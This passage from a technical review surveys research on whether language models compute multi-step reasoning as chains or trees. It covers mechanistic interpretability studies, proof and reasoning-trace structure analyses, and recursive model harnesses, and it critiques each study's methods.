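Both tests matched the associative algorithm in some trained networks and the parity-associative algorithm in others. Li and colleagues found no sign of the sequential or the parallel algorithm. Which of the two algorithms a network learned depended partly on chance, since changing only the order of the training examples could change the result. GPT-2 models split about evenly between them. Pythia models tended to learn the associative algorithm if they had been pretrained on language and the parity-associative one if they started from random weights. Networks that learned the associative algorithm usually handled longer sequences better.

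This is good evidence that a network can solve a chain-shaped task with a tree-shaped computation. However, the experiment favored the tree, because Pythia-160M has only 12 layers. A network that added one permutation per layer could not have handled most of the positions on which it was trained. Sequences of ten permutations would be a fairer test, because both algorithms would fit within the 12 layers. Li and colleagues also point out that their tests check for signs each algorithm must produce, and that a network could show these signs while doing something more complicated.

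The errors do not fit the product rule either, because accuracy was nearly perfect up to about the training length and then dropped steeply.

The networks in this study received the correct arrangement after every permutation during training. Ordinary text seldom provides that much guidance, and Liu and colleagues had already found that transformers may fail to learn a good solution when the training data shows only some of the states. In Siems, Grazzi and colleagues' *Learning State-Tracking from Code Using Linear RNNs* (2026), the permutations are written as program code with occasional print statements, and the network learns by predicting the next token. Some recurrent networks did very well at this, but transformers failed. Perhaps, then, transformers can learn to regroup in pairs under favourable conditions but rarely do so in normal training.

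### Searching for a path

The best-known early study of a tree-shaped problem is Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues' *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer Trained on a Symbolic Multi-Step Reasoning Task* (2024). It trained a transformer with six layers and 1.2 million parameters to find paths through trees with 16 nodes. The model received each tree's links in shuffled order, together with the root and a goal at one of the tips, and had to write the path from the root to the goal. After training on 150,000 trees, it wrote the entire path correctly for 99.7% of 15,000 new ones.

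At a fork, the links below the current node do not show which branch leads to the goal. But each node has only one parent, so only one path leads back up from the goal. The network's first layer attached the name of each node's parent to that node, and a probe could read the whole link after that layer but not before. Each later layer moved one level up the path from the goal, so six layers could cover five links before the network wrote its next token.

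Brinkmann and colleagues checked this by replacing an attention head's output with its output on a different tree that had the same node at the level the head was supposed to have reached. If the head did only what they thought, the replacement should make no difference. For paths of up to five links, the network kept nearly all of its performance.

For longer paths, the network also worked backwards from other nodes at the same time. It stored these partial paths at tokens whose own content it no longer needed, such as commas, and joined them later. For example, joining a path from A through E to B with one from B through C to the goal gives the route from A to the goal. Patching the stored paths had almost no effect when the goal was up to five links away and a large effect beyond that. A third mechanism raised the probability of any child of the current node that was not a dead end, which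 helps the network guess when the other two mechanisms are not enough.

Although the input here is a tree, the dependency graph need not be one. Climbing from the goal to the root is a chain of steps, and the network computed it as a chain when it had enough layers. It computed separate parts and merged them only on longer paths. Labeling this network's reasoning as just a chain or just a tree would therefore be wrong for some inputs, and all three mechanisms could contribute to the same answer.

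Later work found different solutions to similar problems. *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* (2024) trained six-layer networks on directed graphs without cycles, in which a node can have several parents. Its analysis indicates that the networks store, for each node, a set of nodes reachable from it, and that each layer merges these sets. If 3 is reachable from 1, and 5 from 3, the next layer records that 5 is reachable from 1. The distance covered can double with each layer, as in the associative algorithm for permutations, whereas Brinkmann and colleagues' network added one link at a time. *Spectral Journey* (2025) found a third approach in a network that predicts shortest paths using distances between learned representations of the graph.

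Learning the doubling algorithm depended heavily on the training data. Randomly generated graphs mostly had goals one or two steps away, and a network trained on them did poorly on distant goals. A network trained on an even mix of distances was almost perfect. Larger graphs were still harder to learn, and neither adding parameters nor having the network write out intermediate steps removed the difficulty.

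Later theoretical work explains parts of this picture. *Multi-head Transformers Provably Learn Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning via Gradient Descent* (2025) studies one-layer transformers that solve the tree problem in writing, by listing the path from goal to root and reversing it. *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (2026) finds that two layers are enough for a written search that backtracks from dead ends, and that each further layer doubles how far the network can look ahead before each move. It adds that large trained models seem to search by approximate rules of thumb, which its exact construction does not capture.

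### Recovering proofs from activations

In *Towards a Mechanistic Interpretation of Multi-Step Reasoning Capabilities of Language Models*, Hou, Li and colleagues (2023) looked for reasoning trees in attention patterns. Their probe first predicts which of the given statements a solution needs, then how high each one is in the tree.

After GPT-2 was fine-tuned to find the *k*-th smallest of 16 numbers, its lower layers attended to the *k* smallest numbers and its upper layers picked out the right one. To test whether this mattered, the researchers removed some of the model's attention heads. Accuracy fell considerably without the 10% of heads that focused most on numbers of a particular rank, but removing 40% of those that focused on particular positions in the list did little harm.

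They also tested the seven-billion-parameter LLaMA model on short logic problems. It appeared to pick out the relevant statements by its second layer and relate them to each other in its middle layers. But as the number of statements rose from four to 24, the probe's score for finding the relevant ones fell from 45 to 9 out of 100, while the model's accuracy fell only from 95% to 86%. The model evidently still had the information it needed, but in a form this probe could not detect.

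The trees were also very simple. Each had only one derived result per level, so no step merged two derived results, and in the logic problems no statement was more than one step from the answer. The study shows that a model's attention can reflect the order in which it uses information, but it provides almost no evidence about branching and merging.

Zhong, He and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Think with DAGs*, addressed that gap with proofs that branch and merge. A DAG is a directed graph without cycles, like the dependency graphs in this dispute. They gave Qwen3 models a problem followed by one statement from its proof, and trained linear probes on the activations for that statement. The probes predicted how deep a statement lies in the proof, how far apart two statements are and whether one directly supports the other. These probes did much better than probes given the statement without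 the problem, and worked best in the middle layers. Later layers were relatively better at representing deeper statements.

These probes can recover much of a proof's structure before the model has written anything. However, the researchers supply the intermediate conclusions, so the result shows that a model can place a given conclusion in the proof, which is easier than deriving it. The structure grew clearer as the model wrote a correct solution, but its clarity barely changed when the solution was wrong.

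To test whether the structure has any effect, Zhong and colleagues adjusted the activations of Qwen3-4B during its reasoning so that the probes' predictions moved closer to the correct graph. This corrected some wrong answers. The result is better evidence than a probe alone, but the adjustment uses knowledge of the correct proof, so it might work by making the relevant statements more prominent, whether or not the model organises them as a graph.

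### Recalling two facts without writing

The question "What is the currency of the country whose capital is Lima?" requires two facts, that Lima is the capital of Peru and that Peru's currency is the sol. Peru, which links the two facts, is called the bridge entity. This is about the shortest possible chain, and a model that answers immediately has to complete it internally.

In *How does Transformer Learn Implicit Reasoning?*, Ye, Yao and colleagues (2025) trained an eight-layer GPT-2 from scratch on artificial facts of this kind, in a format like "Lima, country, currency". Every fact appeared on its own, but only some also appeared in two-step training questions. The network first memorised its training data. Much later, it began to answer new combinations of facts that had each appeared in two-step questions. In a final stage, it also answered questions whose first fact had appeared only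 on its own, although this required 80% of the facts to appear in two-step training.

The network never learned to use a fact as the second step if that fact appeared in training only on its own. Ye and colleagues then left certain facts out of the second step in training while keeping them in the first. The network failed on new questions that needed those facts in the second step, even though it had learned them and could use them in the first.

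This is probably because the network's activations at each token depend only on that token and earlier ones. The activations at "country" are therefore the same whether the question stops there or continues with "currency", so training on single facts also trains the first step of a two-step question. The second step starts from an internal representation of Peru, whereas a single-fact question starts from the word "Peru", so training on one need not help with the other. In this network, an atomic skill depends on its position in the chain, which may help explain why training on single operations often fails to prepare models for composed tasks.

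The researchers located the bridge entity by patching. They copied the activations at the first relation, "country" in the example, into an unrelated question. If the network then applied that question's final relation to the first question's bridge entity, the activations must have represented the entity in a reusable form. The patching worked mainly in the middle layers. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) likewise used the logit lens to find that the transition from the first fact to the second occurs at the fifth layer of its trained model.

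The logit lens recovered the bridge entity in 92% of cases while the network was still only memorising and could not answer new two-step questions, so recovering the entity did not predict success. A better sign was that different questions with the same bridge entity came to produce similar activations, as in the networks that learned to treat fragments as interchangeable. This similarity was not sufficient either, because in larger networks it appeared well before they could answer new two-step questions.

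Yao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Compositional Generalization from Learned Skills via CoT Training*, compared such training with training in which the network writes the bridge entity before the answer. They used 2,000 entities, 200 relations and another eight-layer network. Without writing the bridge entity, the network learned to handle new combinations of practised facts only after very long training, and it never learned to answer questions made entirely from facts it had seen only individually. When it wrote the bridge entity, it was almost perfect on new combinations of practised facts after about 4,000 training steps and did much better on the other questions.

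The logit lens and interventions revealed a two-stage circuit. The network first works out the bridge entity and writes it down, then uses the written entity and the second relation to produce the answer. Because the second stage starts from a word, as a single-fact question does, the network can reuse what it learned from single facts.

Yao and colleagues instead emphasise that, for practised facts, the bridge entity was readable by the third layer with written steps and by the fifth without them. They think this leaves more layers for the second fact. But once the network has written the bridge entity, it processes the second fact in a new pass through all its layers, so it doesn't need the spare layers in the first pass. Their finding that two layers are enough for the whole task supports this reading. They also report that the network could still predict the answer when they removed the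 written word and ran the trained layers twice in a row instead. The benefit may come from using the same layers a second time, which the network usually does by writing out the step.

Their claim that ordinary transformers cannot process subtasks in parallel is too strong. In this question the second fact does depend on the first, but Brinkmann and colleagues' path-finding network worked on several partial paths at once, and the permutation networks regrouped a whole chain. Regrouping was practical because any series of permutations reduces to a single permutation. To combine "country" and "currency" before it has identified the city, a network would need an answer ready for every possible city. This difference could explain why factual recall looks like a chain inside the network while permutation tracking looks like a tree.

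### Pretrained models

Most of these circuits come from networks with two to twelve layers that learned a single task. *Opening the Black Box* (2026), a survey of the field, describes it as an open question whether the stages of learning seen in such networks also occur in models trained on large amounts of ordinary text.

*Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) examined GPT-J and Llama 3 on factual questions with two to four steps that the models answered correctly. If the models recalled one fact after another, each entity should become readable in a later layer than the one before it. But on three-step questions, GPT-J's final answer became readable at the last token at layer 5 on average, and the two bridge entities only around layers 10 and 11. The model might have recalled some answers directly from associations in its training text, and averages can hide the order within individual questions.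 Even so, a chain that runs steadily from lower to higher layers does not describe these results well.

Other pretrained models may have no internal chain to find. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) trained models with up to eight billion parameters on a trillion tokens, then gave them three people's birth years, three statements that someone else was born in the same year as one of them, and a question about a birth year. Answering required two lookups in the prompt and no recall from training. None of the models reliably beat the 33.3% expected from guessing, and changing the wording or the network design did not help. Frontier models can do more than this without writing out the steps, including most three-digit multiplications, but none of these studies has examined the internal workings of one.

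## Proofs, reasoning traces and recursive systems in practice

Researchers can also study working systems from the outside, by analyzing the proofs and reasoning traces these systems write or by wrapping a model in a program that splits up its problems. These studies use more realistic tasks than Countdown or nested string functions, but researchers have less control because the problems differ in many ways at once. They also usually have to infer the structure of a solution from its text.

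### Lean proofs with two goals

Lean is a language for writing mathematical proofs that a computer can check. Its users write commands called tactics, which simplify the current goal or split it into smaller ones. For example, if the goal is "P if and only if Q", the tactic `constructor` splits it into two goals, "P implies Q" and "Q implies P". Park and colleagues used Lean proofs to test whether the order of difficulty they had found in Countdown also appears in real mathematics. They examined Goedel-Prover-V2-32B, a model trained to write Lean proofs through supervised fine-tuning and then reinforcement learning.

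They measure the effort spent on each goal by counting tactics. If a proof uses *w*₁ tactics on the first goal and *w*₂ on the second, the first goal's share of the effort is

*r* = *w*₁ / (*w*₁ + *w*₂).

A proof is left-heavy if *r* is at least 0.6, right-heavy if it is at most 0.4, and balanced otherwise. One proof from Lean's mathematical library uses three tactics on the first goal and two on the second, so *r* is 0.6 and the proof is left-heavy. Park and colleagues left out proofs by induction, which often pair a trivial case with a long one and would have inflated the right-heavy count.

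| Source of the proofs | Balanced | Left-heavy | Right-heavy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised training data | 51% | 14% | 35% |
| Trained model, problems from that data | 56% | 16% | 29% |
| Trained model, other problems | 68% | 19% | 13% |

The first row describes about 47,000 proofs. For the second, the model made 32 attempts at each of 100 problems, which the researchers chose to match the training data's mix of shapes. For the third, it made 32 attempts at each of 135 problems from the Lean library. Park and colleagues infer that reinforcement learning amplified balanced proofs, which are easier to produce, and suppressed right-heavy ones.

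The researchers call their evidence preliminary, and it is weak. The inference requires a comparison with the model before reinforcement learning, but that version was unavailable, so they used its training data. A model that imitates a set of proofs won't necessarily produce each kind in the same proportion. The researchers also sampled with a setting that makes a model favour its most likely choices, and balanced proofs were already the most common kind. With only 100 problems, a shift of six percentage points could come from just a few problems.

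The shift on the other problems is larger, but there the model's proofs can also be compared with the library's own, of which about 32% were balanced, 34% left-heavy and 34% right-heavy. A far smaller share of the model's proofs were lopsided in either direction, but this may only be because its proofs are short. Two goals that take one tactic each always make a balanced proof, so a model that finishes most goals with a single powerful tactic will look balanced regardless of which goals are harder for it. Park and colleagues also don't describe checking that the generated proofs were valid, so the shares may include failed attempts.

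The parallel with the lookahead bottleneck is also loose. In A ÷ (B − C ÷ D), the outer division needs the result of the bracket, but under all three labels a split proof has two independent branches that meet at the end. Left-heavy and right-heavy proofs differ only in which branch comes first, which largely depends on the wording of the theorem. The splitting tactic also comes before both branches, like an operator in prefix notation. Prefix notation largely closed the gap between left-heavy and right-heavy expressions in Countdown, so the lookahead explanation predicts little or no gap in Lean. If the model does avoid right-heavy proofs, the cause is probably something else.

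### Trees extracted from reasoning traces

Reasoning traces in ordinary language contain no tactics to count, so researchers use another language model to recover their structure. *What Makes a Good Reasoning Chain?* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) does this in five stages.

1. A language model condenses the trace into a sketch with numbered steps.
2. A program cuts the trace into "thoughts" at phrases such as "Wait" or "Alternatively".
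3. The language model matches each thought to one or more steps of the sketch.
4. It labels each thought as a continuation of the one before, an exploration, a return to earlier work or a check.
5. A program adds the thoughts to a tree in order. If a thought belongs to a later step than the thought before it, it goes below that thought. Otherwise the program starts a new branch from the level above the thought's own step.

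A branch in this tree therefore means that the model went back to a step it had already reached or passed. Suppose a model solves (A + B) × (C − D) without backtracking, and the sketch lists the addition, the subtraction and the multiplication as steps 1, 2 and 3. The extracted tree is a single path, although the task merges two independent results. If a model works through ((A + B) × C) − D and goes back to check A + B, the tree has a branch, although the task is a chain. The method cannot show merging because each node has only one parent.

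The trees still help predict whether a trace is correct. Jiang and colleagues collected 1,000 correct and 1,000 incorrect traces for each combination of five models and four benchmarks. They trained a small neural network to classify traces as correct or incorrect using only the tree, and compared it with predictions based on trace length. For a 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, accuracy on a broad test of knowledge rose from 60% with length to 72% with the tree. On programming problems, where length already predicted correctness well, accuracy rose only from 81.6% to 82.2%.

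Some incorrect traces could be identified by many explorations or checks branching from a single step, others by an almost straight path to a deep step or by skipped steps. The results therefore do not support a simple rule that more branching, or less, is better.

### Retries and sub-problems

Many branches in a trace are attempts that the model later abandoned. In *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?*, Feng, Kempe and colleagues (2025) had Claude 3.7 Sonnet convert each trace into a diagram and mark the steps that belonged to failed attempts. The failed-step fraction is the share of steps that were marked. If the model abandoned four of the 16 steps in a trace, the fraction is 25%.

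The study covered ten reasoning models on mathematics and science questions, with 16 traces for each question. It compared only traces that answered the same question, so differences in question difficulty could not explain the result. In all ten models, traces with a lower failed-step fraction were more often correct, and the fraction predicted correctness more consistently than length did. Choosing the trace with the lowest fraction from 64 candidates raised accuracy on a mathematics competition by up to 10%.

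This kind of selection shows only that the fraction predicts success. An editing experiment gives better evidence about cause. When Feng and colleagues removed failed branches from incorrect traces, accuracy rose substantially, which suggests that a failed attempt still influences the model after the model abandons it. The simple product rule doesn't account for this effect because it counts only the steps the answer depends on.

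A later step uses the result of a sub-problem, whereas a retry replaces an earlier attempt. In (A + B) × (C − D), the multiplication uses both earlier results. If a model trying to make 24 abandons one expression for another, no later step needs the result of the first. The branches in the second case form a search tree, like the tree of possible moves in Countdown, and the solution the model finds may be a plain chain. Evidence that failed branches do harm is therefore weak evidence about whether models find it hard to combine separate results.

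The structure a study finds can depend on how it extracts that structure. *ARBOR* (2026) reviews methods that match each step to a sketch, to a successful or failed attempt, or to a node in a dependency graph, as well as methods that label blocks of text by function or group similar internal states of the model. Only a dependency graph corresponds to what the chain and tree accounts describe. *Beyond Input Understanding* (2026), a study of mathematical reasoning in several languages, instructs the model that extracts its graphs to ignore abandoned false starts. A trace with many retries could therefore look like a chain in that study and heavily branched in one that includes false starts.

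### Graphs that allow merging

Several studies from 2026 let a step have more than one parent. In *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) go through a trace in order and have a language model choose which earlier steps each new one builds on. To keep the prompt short, they limit the possible parents to steps on the current main branch and the ends of a few other branches. They consider this sufficient in practice, but the method could miss a merge that involves any other step.

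Logic puzzles allow a stricter approach, because a program can check each claim. Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Structure of Large Language Models*, extracted claims such as "the cell at row 3 and column 4 is 9" from the traces of open models and checked them against the puzzle's rules and solution. A language model then identified which earlier claims each one followed from. The result is close to a true dependency graph, but its arrows are not fully reliable. The researchers inspected 200 of these inferences by hand and found 75.5% fully correct, counting even one missing premise as an error. If such errors are independent, a graph with ten inferences has about a 6% chance of being fully correct.

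The share of correct claims was lower in wider graphs (a correlation of −0.62) and, less strongly, in deeper ones (−0.26). Berdoz and colleagues point out that harder puzzles produce larger and wider graphs, so width may be a sign of difficulty, and the correlations do not show that breadth itself is harder for models than depth. Longer traces also had more checking claims relative to claims that supported the solution, so a trace can grow without its solution needing more steps.

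In *Understanding Failures in LLM Reasoning by Learning Structured Representations of Chain-of-Thought*, Banfi, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) directly compared the trees of Jiang and colleagues with graphs that allow merging. They had a small language model judge every pair of steps in a trace and label the connection, for example as an inference, background knowledge or a repetition. They then combined repeated steps and trained a neural network to predict from the graph, without its text, whether the answer was correct. The table shows the accuracy of the predictions on graduate-level science questions.

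| Model that wrote the traces | Length only | Tree | Graph with merging |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 65.9% | 68.2% | 70.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 57.6% | 62.9% | 65.4% |
| MiMo-7B-RL | 61.4% | 63.0% | 64.8% |

Allowing merges improved the predictions by about two percentage points, so merges carry some information that the trees lack. Banfi and colleagues looked for the steps that most affected the network's predictions. In correct traces, these were mostly in the first quarter, where the model set up the problem and divided it into parts. In incorrect traces, they were more often steps in the middle with many incoming arrows, which the researchers describe as overloaded.

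This is consistent with the finding of He and colleagues that models struggle with tasks that merge results, but does not confirm it. An incoming arrow can also stand for background knowledge or a comment on an earlier step, so an overloaded step does not necessarily combine several computed results. Harder questions may also produce both more threads and more wrong answers. Banfi and colleagues acknowledge that the pattern does not show that these steps cause the errors.

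### Programs that split the problem

Other researchers supply the structure from outside, with a system that divides a problem and calls a model on the parts. Early methods of this kind include Least-to-Most Prompting, Decomposed Prompting and *Tree of Problems* (2024). In *Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025), the model decides how to divide the problem. The system stores the prompt, which can be millions of tokens long, as a variable in a Python environment and at first gives the model only a short description of it. The model then writes code that reads parts of the prompt, passes pieces to other model calls and saves the results, until it has an answer.

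At recursion depth 0, the model can run code but cannot call other models. At depth 1 it can call ordinary language models, and at greater depths it can call other recursive models. Recursion depth limits how far calls can nest and need not match the depth of the task's dependency graph. The table shows scores out of 100 on two tasks. One has 20 questions about pairs of entries in a long list, and the other has multiple-choice questions about large collections of code.

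| Main model and task | Plain model | Depth 0 | Depth 1 | Depth 2 | Depth 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, pairs | 0.1 | 43.9 | 58.0 | 65.5 | 76.0 |
| GPT-5, code | 24.0 | 58.0 | 62.0 | 66.0 | 58.0 |
| Qwen3-Coder, pairs | 0.1 | 17.3 | 23.1 | 19.0 | 21.1 |
| Qwen3-Coder, code | 20.0 | 66.0 | 56.0 | 54.0 | 44.0 |

Much of the improvement appears at depth 0, before the model can hand part of the problem to another model. This part must come from running code and from not having to read the whole prompt at once. On the code questions, the prompt sometimes exceeded the plain models' limits. Deeper recursion helped GPT-5 with pairs, where a system has to judge nearly every entry, but made Qwen3-Coder worse at the code questions. The researchers attribute this decline to frequent syntax errors, which also spread to Qwen3-Coder's sub-calls.

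The agent closest to a chain in this comparison reads the input in order and repeatedly summarises what it has found. With GPT-5 as the main model, it scored 58.0 on the code questions, close to the recursive system's 62.0 at depth 1, but only 0.1 on the questions about pairs, where the recursive system scored 58.0. These scores are not a fair test of chains against trees, because summaries discard details that a question about pairs may require, and because GPT-5-nano wrote the summaries while the stronger GPT-5-mini handled the recursive system's sub-calls.

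In a further test, on long problems made of interdependent parts, GPT-5.2 solved 38.7% on its own and 50.6% as a recursive model. Its score rose from 36.6% to 93.0% in chess but fell from 26.0% to 5.6% in mathematics and from 40.4% to 11.0% in computer science. Adding hints on how to divide the problems raised the overall score to 65.6%, and the recursive model then outscored the plain one in every subject. With the hints, it reliably wrote out a graph of the problem and solved each node in a separate call.

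The experiment shows that solving a problem by following its dependency graph can help. It does not show that GPT-5.2 works this way unaided, and the effect of the hints suggests that the model often fails to find a good way to divide a problem, even when it has the means to use one.

### Familiar parts and fresh contexts

These gains may occur because a good division turns an unfamiliar task into familiar ones. *Language model harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers* (Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab, 2026) develops this idea for harnesses, the programs around models that determine what each call contains. In many agents, every call contains the full history of the task, which on long tasks may look like nothing in the model's training. A harness that divides the task well can keep each call short and familiar. This lowers the coverage factor in He and colleagues' bound, because the situations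 in the long task resemble those the model was trained on.

To test this, they trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with reinforcement learning on short versions of six tasks, then tested it on versions two to 64 times longer. In the recursive harness, its score on the long versions rose roughly in step with its score on the short ones. Without a harness, the model often did better on the short versions but improved much less on the long ones. If a short program could solve a task, a harness without sub-calls also generalised well. Generalisation depended on sub-calls when a task required a judgement about each entry, which code alone could not make.

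Imposed structure did not help every model. On eight harder benchmarks, before any extra training, the recursive harness lowered the same Qwen3 model's average from 22.6 to 15.3 but raised the stronger Qwen3.8-27B's from 30.5 to 46.1. Further supervised training raised the stronger model's average to 58.5, and the share of tasks on which it made sub-calls rose from 43% to 97%. But the strategies in that training came from another model, Claude Opus 5.5, which had studied separate examples from the same benchmarks. Reinforcement learning on the same kind of synthetic tasks, without those strategies as hints, reached an average of 52.9.

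Recursion also helped on a task that is a chain. The researchers took 87 problems that the trained model solved 97.5% of the time and arranged them in sequences of four, where each correct answer unlocked the next problem. The product rule predicts that the model would complete 0.975^4, or about 90%, of the sequences, though this is probably a little too high because they chose problems the model did well on. When the model worked through all four problems in one continuous history, it completed 55.2% of the sequences, even with two attempts at each problem.

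Training the model to solve one problem and hand the rest to a new copy of itself with an empty history raised the success rate to 77.5%. Suggesting the handover in the prompt, without this training, lowered it to 47.2%. The sequence has the same four steps in the same order with or without the handover, and no step combines separate results. The extra training may account for part of the gain, but the rest most likely came from each copy having less to read.
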